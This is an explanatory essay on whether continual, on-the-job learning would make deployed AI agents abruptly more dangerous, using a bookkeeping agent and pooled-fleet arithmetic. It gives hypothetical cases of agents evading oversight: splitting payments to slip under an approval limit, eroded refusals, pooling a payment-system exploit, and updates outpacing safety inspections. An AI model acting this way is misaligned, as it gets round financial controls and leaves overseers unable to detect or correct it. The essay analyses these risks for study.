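# Would on-the-job learning make deployed AI agents suddenly more dangerous?

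## What it would mean for an AI agent to learn on the job

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It can read files, run other software, write to a database and check its own results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and keep accounts. In most of these agents, the model does not change while it works, so an agent does not gain skill from a year at a firm the way an employee would.

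Continual learning is any lasting change that a system makes from experience after deployment. It can be as small as saving a note about how a user likes reports laid out. On-the-job learning is continual learning good enough that an agent improves at its work over weeks and months, as a capable employee does. Some people expect that this ability would make agents already deployed everywhere more capable and more dangerous almost at once. Others expect the ability to arrive visibly, one part at a time. The disagreement depends largely on how agents run today and where they could store what they learn.

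### How a deployed agent works now

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from the text it receives. During training, the developer gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good, then saves a copy, called a checkpoint, tests it and releases it. After that, the weights don't change. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

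Some developers promise customers that a released model's weights will not change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for programmers who build on Claude models, Anthropic does not change the weights under an existing model name and gives each updated version a new name. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model's release date as June 9, 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives its successor's as September 1. Fable 5's weights did not change in the twelve weeks between, however much work it did for customers.

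The developer runs many copies of the checkpoint to serve many customers at once. Each running copy, working on one user's task, is called an instance, and all the instances running at a given time make up a fleet. Instances of the same checkpoint have identical weights and differ only in the text they are processing.

That text sits in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. The window holds everything the model can refer to while it writes a response, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens (word fragments) for each of its current models, about the length of a dozen novels. Accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows. On long jobs, the surrounding software may condense the earlier part into a summary, which loses detail.

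A model can learn a good deal from the text in its context window. If the window contains three invoices coded in an unusual way, the model will usually code a fourth to match. But the next session starts with the same weights and none of that text, unless something outside the model has saved it.

### A bookkeeping agent on its first day and its hundredth

A food distributor might give its bookkeeping to an agent. The agent would match bank statements to the ledger, enter invoices, explain why spending differs from the budget, and estimate costs that the firm has incurred but not yet paid.

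On the first day, the agent enters a courier's bill for product samples under travel. The firm's accountant corrects it, because this company keeps a separate account for samples. The correction is now in the agent's context window, so it gets the rest of the day's sample shipments right. Later it spends an hour on a supplier's balance that will not reconcile, works out that the supplier closes its month on the 25th, and then the session ends.

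Without continual learning, the agent makes the same mistakes on its hundredth day as on its first. It files the courier's bill under travel again and loses another hour to the same supplier. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes this as the normal condition of agents with frozen weights, which start from zero when a difficult request comes back. The accountant can type both rules into the agent's instructions, but then the accountant has done the learning rather than the agent.

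If the agent can keep notes in a file, it writes down the samples rule and the supplier's odd closing date on day one, and by day one hundred it has a few hundred such entries. It makes far fewer of the old mistakes. This is continual learning, and products that do it are already on sale. Ramp, which sells an accounting agent, reports 70 percent fewer corrections within the first month as the agent learns a customer's accounting logic, though that is the company's own figure.

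On-the-job learning would give an agent more than a longer list of rules. After three month-end closes, a good human bookkeeper knows which managers send their expenses late and plans for the delay. She stops at an invoice that looks wrong before she can name the rule it breaks, and she handles a new kind of transaction sensibly because it resembles several old ones. By day one hundred, an agent that learned on the job would similarly do better than it did at the start, even on work that nobody had corrected.

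Current AI models have plenty of room to improve at bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies, and gave them no way to learn from one task to the next. The best model met 56.4 percent of the graders' criteria, and no model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. Faulty reasoning accounted for 59 to 79 percent of the three strongest models' errors, while failures to gather information or follow instructions made up only about a quarter. If real firms are similar, notes about a company's habits would fix the smaller share of the errors. Real firms may not be that similar, because the test put the relevant facts in files the agent could open, and in a real office many of those facts are known to employees but not written down.

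Tablan and colleagues directly measured how much notes help an agent. Their agent handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank, four times each, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each attempt, it wrote a short rule into a store for later use. When it learned only whether it had succeeded or failed, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without notes. When it also saw the correct actions after a failure, the figure was 2.6 times. These gains are large, but they came from repeating the same tasks, so they show that an agent can reuse an answer and are little evidence of broader skill. Reuse was also unreliable, since the main model solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes, even after seeing the answers. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

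### Where a lasting change can be stored

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) sets out the options using θ for an agent's weights and *s* for everything the agent keeps outside them. An update takes θ, *s* and some new experience *e*, and returns a new pair, θ′ and *s*′. If the model is frozen, θ′ always equals θ, so whatever the agent learns has to go into *s*. Engineers call the software that holds *s* the harness. It finds files for the model, passes the model's commands to other programs and selects what goes into the context window.

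A model's weights can hold the widest range of things, from facts to skills to something like judgment. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, ranks them as the most stable place to store a lesson and the most expensive to update. A person cannot read the weights to see what has changed. Each update also requires training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety testing, which Tablan and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for many organizations.

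Training a network on new material can also make it worse at what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The same weights take part in many skills, and training moves them in whatever direction reduces errors on the new material. Nothing in the basic procedure protects the earlier skills. Researchers described the effect in small networks in 1989, and it persists in large language models. Hou and colleagues review experiments in which models lost reasoning ability and reading comprehension as developers trained them on one set of tasks after another, and others in which safety behavior weakened too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same weights as everything else, so the loss of safety behavior is unsurprising. Some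 of the measured loss is recoverable, and developers can partly prevent forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new or by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Even so, our bookkeeping agent might become worse at payroll after heavy training on one distributor's ledgers.

As a compromise, the developer can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights alone. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a large table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin tables and only they change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, the starting value recommended by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, *B* and *A* together contain about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that a small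 body of training data does not need a trillion weights to record it. An adapter could plausibly hold one firm's way of coding transactions, but it is less suited to a large change of skill, which Transformer compares to trying to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual with sticky notes.

Text memory, such as the notes file in the bookkeeping example, changes how an agent behaves without changing its weights. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a typical arrangement, a directory of files that the agent can create, read, update and delete, and that persists between sessions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have some form of text memory. It works well for facts, rules and past cases, it is easy to write, and a person can open the file and correct it. But a note has no effect until the agent retrieves it. *Memento-Skills* (2026) calculates the agent's chance of acting correctly by multiplying,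 for each stored item, the chance that the agent retrieves it by the chance that the model acts correctly with that item in view, then adding up the results. Suppose the agent finds the samples rule nine times in ten and codes the bill correctly 95 percent of the time when it does, but only 20 percent of the time when it opens some other note instead. With these made-up numbers, it will be right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 of the time, or about 88 percent.

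An agent can also improve through its tools and the rest of the harness. It might write a small program that matches bank lines to invoices, save it, and run it every morning. Voyager, an early agent that played the video game Minecraft, built up a library of programs this way. People add to the harness too. Accounting Today's *Ramp launches Stack for accounting firms* describes a product whose harness supplies the firm's documented process for payroll entries and the connection to its payroll data, while the model does the reasoning. Changes like these work well for procedures that somebody can spell out, but poorly for hunches.

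What an agent learns can move from one of these places to another. Hou and colleagues describe a method that first collects skills in an external library and then trains the model until it no longer needs the library. A company could do the same with its agents' notes, collecting them cheaply as text for a month and then training the model's weights on the best of them. Researchers have begun to compare methods to test whether these kinds of learning are one ability or several.

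### Changes for one user and changes for all

Each human bookkeeper has to learn a new skill individually, but an AI developer needs to produce improved weights only once. All instances of a checkpoint run on the same weights, so when a developer replaces that checkpoint with a better one, every instance that uses the replacement has the improvement from its first task, along with any new faults. The argument for a sudden jump in danger depends on this sharing of weights more than on any other fact.

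How quickly new weights spread depends on who decides when to switch. For some older Claude models, Anthropic offers an alias, a short name that points to the newest dated version, so a program that uses the alias gets new weights without its owner doing anything. Customers who specify an exact version keep the old weights until they choose to move or Anthropic retires the model. Anthropic will retire Fable 5 on June 9, 2027 at the earliest.

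Many changes never spread this far. If the distributor's agent saves a note, the agent at the bakery next door has no access to it. But both text memory and weight changes can be either private or shared. A developer can train an adapter for one customer and load it only for that customer's instances. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, a lesson that one agent writes becomes available to every agent connected to the same memory store, whichever user it serves. The lesson can also remain in use after the model that wrote it is replaced. When the researchers gave each of two models the other's accumulated notes, both did better than they had without notes, although one gained much more than the other.

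Sharing lessons also doesn't always help. The distributor's rule about samples would cause errors in the books of a firm that has no such account, and the supplier's closing date is useful only to that supplier's customers. But checking whether an invoice has already been paid would help almost any firm. Before a lesson from one firm can safely go to the whole fleet, a person or a system has to work out whether it applies to other firms.

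## The argument for a sudden jump, and the case for gradual change

Much of the debate about a sudden jump goes back to *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. The essay mainly explains why he expected slower progress than many of his guests did toward AGI (artificial general intelligence), which loosely means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for jobs such as tidying interview transcripts. He scored the models five out of ten at these jobs and still hired a person, because people, unlike the models, got better with practice.

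Patel doubts that written notes can close this gap. He imagines a music school where each student gets one try at the saxophone, then leaves instructions for the next student, who has never played. Nobody would learn to play, even if the instructions became excellent. He estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025.

For the same reason, Patel expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they can learn on the job. A developer might be able to merge what many copies of a model have learned, which is impossible with people. If copies work as bookkeepers, lawyers and programmers, a single model is in effect learning every job at once. Patel thought such a model might quickly become a superintelligence without any further progress in algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion."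 The more familiar kind of intelligence explosion involves AI systems designing successively better AI systems, whereas Patel's version needs only agents that do ordinary work and a way to combine what they learn.

In the same essay, however, Patel expected plenty of warning. He wrote that AI companies have good reason to release any advance quickly, so the public would see a broken early version of continual learning long before one that matched human learning. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human.

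Others expected it sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked, according to Transformer. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds of it happening by the end of 2028.

### How Patel's view developed

Patel argued more directly against a sudden arrival in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that continual learning would not be a "one-and-done achievement" and compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context window. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this ability was powerful, and developers have been improving it since. Patel predicted that AI companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that matching humans might take another five to ten years.

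He granted that a company that suddenly had a complete solution would win outright. But he thought it more likely that one company would make some initial progress, and that rivals would work out the method by using the product and soon have their own versions. Earlier advantages that people had expected to snowball, such as having more chatbot users, had not stopped competitors from catching up. He also expected diminishing returns as more agents contributed experience.

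The December essay also gives a more concrete picture of pooling, which Patel credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialized agents would work, then bring what they had learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which the developer would train in batches. A lesson from one agent would reach the others only after the next round of training. The developer could test the new version before releasing it, though it would have to accept some delay.

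In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* considered a developer that updates its main model every day, using millions of sessions of work. A safety check before release would then cover a model that customers stopped using a day later. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead, and argues against fixing safety rules in law now. He also predicts that the returns to being ahead will accelerate, because the best model will attract the most difficult work and the most useful feedback. That would put pressure on companies to release models early. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If models learned mainly from use, Patel writes, a delay like that would lose four months of learning.

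This is hard to reconcile with the December essay, in which rivals quickly caught up with any leader. Both could be true if a rival can copy a learning method by studying the product, but can't copy the experience that the leader's agents have gathered. Patel acknowledges that merging many customers' separately updated weights may be harder than updating one customer's, but says only that this too will be solved in time.

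### What has to be added to get from value to danger

The discontinuity Patel describes is mostly in what models can do and what that is worth. A bookkeeping agent that becomes twice as useful is not necessarily more dangerous. It might even be safer, if it learns to phone a supplier before paying into a new bank account. Anyone who concludes that danger would jump also has to argue that the agent's new skills could cause harm and that existing safeguards would not prevent it.

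Samuel Knoche makes part of that argument in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026). An overhang is unused potential that one missing ability would release at once. Knoche points out that a language model's weights and its context window each hold more than any human memory, but nothing passes from the context window to the weights. He compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but can't form new ones. If researchers found a way to connect the two, new experience could build on the large stock of knowledge and skill the model already has.

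Knoche cites two Google research designs, Titans and Hope, as evidence that such a connection may be close. In both, some of the weights change while the model is running. In one experiment, the researchers taught a model two little-documented languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost its Manchu when it was given Kalamang. A version with three layers of memory, updated at different speeds, kept almost all of its ability in Manchu. These systems were small, though. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch on the Hope design had 1.3 billion weights, and Knoche says it is unclear whether the methods will scale.

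Knoche warns that if a model's weights keep changing after release, the deployed model can drift away from the one that passed the tests. A less obvious problem, according to Knoche, is that a model's trained behavior depends on how it classifies things, including what it counts as deception or harm. If learning changes those categories, a refusal may stop working even though nobody has trained the model to stop refusing.

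Suppose our bookkeeping agent has been trained not to help anyone dodge financial controls. After months at a firm with lax habits, it might come to treat splitting a large payment in two, each part below the limit for a manager's approval, as ordinary scheduling. It would then split the payment while still refusing a request to "evade the approval rule."

Knoche concludes that if continual learning really is a main bottleneck, solving it could produce a sudden jump in general ability. The jump would bring new risks at the same time, because it would come from a learning method whose effects on safety are poorly understood.

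However, Knoche's own comparison suggests a more gradual change. The research group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Knoche notes that this length doubled about every seven months over six years, then about every four to five months from 2024, a change that many people attribute to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four and a half months multiplies it by about 6.3. That is a large acceleration, but people had months to notice it. If continual learning had a similar effect, danger might rise faster without jumping.

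### The argument in five steps

The two essays can be combined into an argument that on-the-job learning would cause a discontinuous jump in danger, meaning a rise far above the earlier trend that happens too fast for people to respond. The argument has five steps, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Step | Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The ability comes whole. Agents go from learning little to learning as well as a capable employee within a short time. | Partial versions improve over several years, or learning works well in some kinds of work and badly in others. |
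| Reach | The ability spreads quickly to agents that are already at work. | Customers stay on old versions, running costs limit use, or firms need months to adapt. |
| Pooling | Developers merge what many instances learn, so that every instance has it. | Most lessons help only the firm they came from, merging damages the model, or customers refuse to share their data. |
| Danger | More competent agents do more harm, because safeguards don't improve along with them. | Agents get better at their work while serious incidents become rarer, and safety behavior survives repeated updates. |
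| Notice | The change outruns the people who would have to detect it and respond. | Developers catch faults early and reverse them before they do serious harm. |

Patel accepts pooling and a strong form of reach, but he rejects sudden arrival and, with it, much of the notice step. In the December essay, he dismisses the idea that businesses would be slow to adopt AI workers as good as human ones. He argues that such a worker could read a company's files in minutes, and that an employer could copy one that had already proved itself instead of risking a new hire. This argument is persuasive for an AI that can already do the whole job, but much weaker for an early version that learns some things and forgets others, which a cautious firm would want to try out first.

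The full conclusion requires all five steps to hold. Someone who gave each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 17 percent chance (0.7^5). At 90 percent each, it would be about 59 percent. But danger could still rise quickly even if one of the steps failed. If pooling were impossible, for example, every agent might still learn well on its own, and danger could rise across the fleet as fast as the individual agents learned.

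How much warning people get depends on how quickly a model changes compared with how often it is inspected. A developer that updated its model daily would release about ninety versions between quarterly inspections. Most of them might differ very little, but an inspector who found a problem would have to work out when it began and what the model had done since.

### Sutskever's eager student

Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever in November 2025, and they discussed what it would mean to release a system built mainly to learn. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. He argued that the usual idea of AGI, a finished mind that can already do every job, is misleading because people can't do that either. They have a foundation of skills and learn the rest. He pictured a superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to become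 a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

Patel replied with his merging argument, asking whether there would be an intelligence explosion if copies of this student learned every job at the same time and combined their knowledge. Sutskever thought that very rapid economic growth was possible, but that its speed was hard to predict. A very efficient worker would accelerate growth, but the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster.

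Over the previous year, Sutskever had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and showing it to the world early. His company had planned to build superintelligence directly, without selling weaker products along the way. He still saw advantages in that plan, but said that it too would involve a gradual release. He argued that people find it very hard to imagine a powerful system from a description, and that governments and companies would act differently once they had seen one. He predicted that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety when their systems began to feel powerful.

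In his view, then, the AI would be a powerful learner, but people would see it being introduced. Much would also depend on the developer's choices. Releasing the learner to a few hospitals and software firms first would give people time to see how fast it learned, but a company that had fallen behind its competitors might not want to wait.

### A jump from a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a jump for different reasons. He thinks language models will never be capable of open-ended learning, the kind that takes a person from novice to expert over twenty years or lets a civilization invent new sciences. In his view, notes and longer context windows can't replace this, because a model with fixed weights can only interpret new ideas using the concepts it already has. A person who studies an unfamiliar field for months picks up new concepts,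 so a page that once made no sense becomes easy to read.

Developers could respond by regularly retraining the model on its own experience. Byrnes accepts that this would be real continual learning, since the weights would change, but he doubts it would get very far with language models. This second claim is a prediction about what would work in practice, and it matters more here because Patel and Kokotajlo both have retraining on experience in mind.

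Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the ability will come instead from a new type of AI that learns more as the human brain does. He guesses that getting such a system from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take zero to thirty person-years of research and at most two calendar years. It might need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card. He expects that its developers would still be testing it when it became superintelligent, so it probably would not have been deployed yet.

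If Byrnes is right, the jump would come from a different kind of system and have little to do with the agents businesses use now. Nobody would be adding a missing ability to agents already deployed, and there would be no customers' experience to pool. The overhang would be in computer chips, since he expects the world to have enough to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. Staged rollouts and public trials of today's agents would therefore give little warning. Tests of the new system might not help much either, because it could fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

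Byrnes explains the short interval by comparing such a system to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He writes that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would be useless for a long time, but once it could learn as people do, nothing would keep it at their level.

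The usual objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that highly profitable technologies rarely appear in one leap. If an ingredient offered a large, easy improvement, someone would probably have used it already in a weaker system. Byrnes concedes that such leaps are rare, but he lists a few simple ideas that people overlooked for years, such as wheels on suitcases, and says he can't see what would slow progress in this case. That is fairly weak support for so short a period, because no one has built the system and a new technology's obstacles are often hard to foresee.

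Some researchers are already working on alternatives to language models. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable." The company is open enough about its work to appear on an investment firm's podcast, although outsiders may not be able to tell how close it is to succeeding.

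Byrnes has also revised part of his view. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the *Doom Debates* podcast, he said he should not have predicted that language models would "plateau," because they keep improving in many ways. He said that, if pressed on what he would have guessed earlier, he would have to admit some surprise at how powerful they had become. He still expects them to fall short of people on work unlike anything in their training data, and a new type of AI to overtake them.

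### The case for gradual change

People who expect gradual change can accept that on-the-job learning would be very powerful while disputing that it would arrive all at once. Competition gives companies a reason to release half-working versions, as Patel argued in 2025. That reason would be stronger if models learned mainly from use, because a company that kept its learner private until it was perfect would deprive it of the experience it needed to improve.

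Learning on the job should also become effective earlier for some kinds of work than for others. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to Patel's first essay, suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting. AI systems can do this too, but they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. Greenblatt considers these to be differences of degree and says AI is improving at both.

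If so, agents should learn first on tasks with clear results. A bank reconciliation balances or it doesn't, and a program passes or fails its tests. But when our bookkeeping agent estimates what the distributor owes for services it hasn't yet been billed for, it may not learn how far off it was for months, and it may never learn whether a tactful email to a late-paying customer did any good. An agent could become excellent at reconciliations years before it improved at estimates or emails.

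Patel gives another reason to expect on-the-job learning to develop gradually. At a dinner he describes, a biologist mentioned having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs involve many small skills of this kind. Building a training program for each skill isn't worthwhile, but partial learners could pick up some of them well before they could learn them all.

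This process has arguably begun. Wang's *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (2026) points out that an agent can get better at finding information, choosing tools or checking that a job is finished while its model stays the same. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and that this needs no breakthrough.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar case in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) and questions the saxophone analogy. An AI "student" can take in millions of words of instructions, write its own tools, and restart from exactly the same state as often as necessary. Mowshowitz thinks that memory, adapters and occasional retraining could teach a model Patel's preferences, even if none of them is how a human learns.

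Each partial version would also use up some of the overhang. As an invented example, suppose an agent can do 40 percent of a bookkeeper's work today and could do 90 percent if it learned as well as a person. If it could learn that well tomorrow, its share of the work would jump by 50 points. But if notes had already raised the share to 55 percent, better tools to 65 and weekly retraining to 80, learning as well as a person would add only 10 points. The same reasoning applies to any overhang that developers can use a little at a time.

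Finally, people can learn from watching the early stages. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel observed that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, saw failures and corrected them. If a learning agent picked up a bad habit in a thousand small firms, it would be a nuisance to them, but everyone else could learn from it. This is probably the strongest part of the gradual case, since it directly addresses the notice step. But it holds only if the early failures are small and resemble the later ones.

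### Why a gradual start might not last

Kokotajlo agrees that the early stages would be gradual. In his reply to Patel's first essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he described developers adding a round of training every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. Updating daily instead of weekly gets lessons to other agents sooner but doesn't make the model learn more from each experience, so this part of his forecast looks much like Patel's.

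The difference comes later, when Kokotajlo expects AI systems to take over much of the work of AI research and so find better learning methods far sooner than people would. In a comment on Patel's December essay, he suggested that an advance needing another 5 to 15 years at the current pace might then take 1 to 3. In *AI 2027*, a more humanlike learning method replaces clumsy but frequent retraining partway through a single year. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he still expected something like this, although later than in the scenario.

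He also suggested that agents could learn slowly on their own but quickly as a group. A large group might notice that customers needed some skill, build practice tasks for it, and train the shared model on the results. Even if the group needed a thousand times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it quickly. Kokotajlo's example of something this wouldn't work for is winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to practice in a thousand different wars.

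A single discovery could also interrupt a gradual trend. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, commented on Patel's first essay that the limitation it described looked like one that holds until someone finds a "magic trick." His example was using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. Mowshowitz estimates that developers took about two years to have that idea and commit to it, but only about four months to implement it fully once they knew it worked.

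Steady improvement in an agent's skills can also produce a sudden change in how people use it. Patel refers to the "O-ring" character of office work, using an economics term for production in which one faulty part can ruin the whole. Suppose a month-end close has twenty stages, and the agent has to get all of them right. If it is 90 percent reliable at each stage, and errors are independent, it will complete the close correctly about 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent reliability, that rises to 36 percent, and at 99 percent, to 82 percent. Over that range, the agent goes from needing an accountant to check everything to needing only occasional help. Many firms might decide within the same few months that their agents need less checking, and give them much more access to money and records.

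This weakens the earlier argument about using up the overhang. The last 10 points of ability might matter more than the previous 40 if they persuade people to stop checking the agent's work. But people control access to a company's bank account, and they can grant it slowly.

Patel and Kokotajlo both predict partial products and small early failures, so these are poor evidence for deciding between the two views. Better evidence would be whether the time between major improvements is shrinking, and whether an agent that learns well from clear feedback, as in programming, also begins to improve at work where nobody can quickly tell it whether it was right.

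## How much a million learning agents could gain from pooled experience

If a developer could merge what every instance learned, its fleet would gain experience far faster than any person can, but it might not gain skill at the same rate. Simple arithmetic shows how far skill could lag behind experience, though nobody yet runs such a fleet.

### One day of work

Suppose that a million agents do bookkeeping and similar office work, under these assumptions:

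| Assumption | Value used | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | 1 million agents | A real fleet could be much smaller or larger. |
| Working time | 8 hours a day, every day | Agents can run all night, or sit idle. |
| Value of an hour | The same as an hour of human practice | Current models need many more examples than people do. |
| Merging | Complete and immediate | Lessons can conflict, repeat one another or help only one firm. |
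| Human career | 80,000 hours (40 years of 2,000 hours) | Few people do one job for that long. |

The fleet works 8 million hours a day, the same number that 100 people work over their whole careers. That is 4,000 working years a day, or one about every 22 seconds. A human bookkeeper who learns a firm's habits over three month-end closes needs about 500 hours of work, which the fleet completes in under six seconds.

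The most generous of these assumptions is probably that an agent learns as much from an hour of work as a person does. If agents needed a thousand times as much data as a person, as in Kokotajlo's example, a day of the fleet's work would teach it as much as a person learns in 8,000 hours, or four working years. The fleet would still learn over a thousand times faster than an employee.

However, 8 million hours of experience collected in one day don't include the long-term results that 8 million hours in sequence would. After its first Monday, the fleet has a million workdays of experience, but no information about how any of that day's decisions turn out months later.

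### Calendar time and learning effort

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit distinguishes between progress that is continuous in learning effort, where each extra hour of practice adds only a little skill, and progress that is continuous in calendar time, where each extra day adds only a little. Kulveit's example is AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Their progress looks much less like a jump when plotted against learning effort instead of the date.

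The imaginary fleet could improve gradually with learning effort and still seem to change suddenly in calendar time. It might pass through every stage that a human trainee does, including one in which it makes clumsy attempts to get around a payment limit. But if it gets through a trainee's first year in 22 seconds, no one will be watching when it makes those attempts.

This matters because continuity, Kulveit argues, implies systems "somewhere in between." A model might have some tendency to deceive people before it was any good at deception. A developer that tested for deception throughout training could find such a model, study it and slow down. Kulveit adds that continuity doesn't make AI safe by itself. Here it would help only if somebody ran the tests while the in-between model existed.

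Developers have some control over this. A developer that merged lessons into the weights once a week would see no change for seven days, then a single update based on 56 million hours of work. It could instead feed in the same material in small portions, save a checkpoint after each, and test the checkpoints in order before releasing the last one. This would let it examine the intermediate systems, but it would take time and a lot of testing. Notes that pass automatically between agents through a shared store don't provide a similar pause for testing.

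### From experience to skill

A common way to model diminishing returns is a power law:

*S* = *kE*^*a*

Here *S* is skill, *E* is experience, *k* is a constant that sets the units, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller *a* is, the faster the returns diminish. Learning curves for people, factories and neural networks often have roughly this shape. Multiplying experience by a million multiplies skill by 10^(6*a*).

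| Exponent *a* | Gain from doubling experience | Gain from 1,000 times the experience | Gain from 1,000,000 times the experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 15% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.3 | 23% | 8 times | 63 times |

No one has measured *a* for a large fleet of agents that learn on the job, and "63 times as skilled" has no obvious meaning without a measure of skill, such as the error rate. If our bookkeeping agent gets eight entries in a hundred wrong, a fourfold improvement would reduce that to two in a hundred, and a 63-fold improvement to about one in 800. An accountant would have to keep checking the agent's work at two errors in a hundred, but might well stop at one in 800.

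The formula also implies that most of the gain comes early. At *a* = 0.3, the fleet is 63 times as skilled after one day as a single agent that worked alone for a day. Over the next 99 days, the fleet's total experience grows a hundredfold, but its skill grows only fourfold. If a developer turned on pooling for agents already at work, their skill could rise steeply and then climb slowly for months, much as the argument for a jump predicts.

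That result assumes that the agents start with almost no relevant experience. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel before release. If such training equals 8 million hours of practice at a task, the fleet's first day only doubles the total, and skill rises by 7 to 23 percent. If it equals 800 million hours, skill rises by well under 1 percent on the first day. The steep early gains would therefore come in whatever earlier training had left out, such as how a particular industry settles disputed invoices.

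Patel also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that bears on the size of *a*. Ord pieced together published charts for OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models and concluded that total computing spent on reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to give a boost similar to the step from one GPT generation to the next. If experience from real work improved agents at the same rate, a million agents would gain about one such step over a single agent. That is a small gain for a millionfold increase, but advancing a GPT generation in a day would still be startling. The estimate rests on few data points, and it concerns tasks that companies built for training, from which agents may learn more or less than they would from real work.

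### What the millionth agent adds

Patel applies the same reasoning to the number of agents. He writes that each of the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from its work, and each of the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and says he wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of instances. At *a* = 0.3, adding 1,000 agents raises skill by 23 percent when there are already 1,000, but by 0.03 percent when there are already 999,000.

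One commenter replied that consulting might not have many rare cases, but that many other jobs do. In AI research or physical work, the commenter argued, even the billionth copy could find something important that all the others had missed. The commenter also thought that automating all of a job as complicated as AI research would be worth far more than automating 90 to 99 percent of it, so much of the value could come from handling the rare cases.

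Suppose a certain kind of invoice fraud turns up once in 10 million hours of bookkeeping, and each agent works eight hours a day. A fleet of a thousand agents would see it about once every three and a half years. A million agents would see it about every 30 hours, or nearly 300 times a year. Learning to spot it would hardly change the fleet's average error rate, so a power law fitted to average performance could miss the benefit of a very large fleet.

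Some rare findings would be harmful. For example, an agent might discover that a widely used payment system lets one user both create and approve a transfer if the session times out at the right moment. If the agents pooled this finding, every instance would know it. Rare cases could therefore matter more for danger than for ordinary productivity.

But meeting a rare case helps only if the agent notices it and can learn from very few examples. If the model needed a thousand examples of the fraud, even a million agents would take about three and a half years to collect them.

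### How much computing a lesson takes

A learner's sample efficiency is how much it improves from each example. In his reply to Patel's first essay, Greenblatt used this idea to argue that adding human-level learning to today's AI at today's budgets would have dramatic results. He estimated that a human lifetime of thinking and learning takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and that AI companies would soon use 10^27 to train one model. That is enough for about 3,300 human lifetimes.

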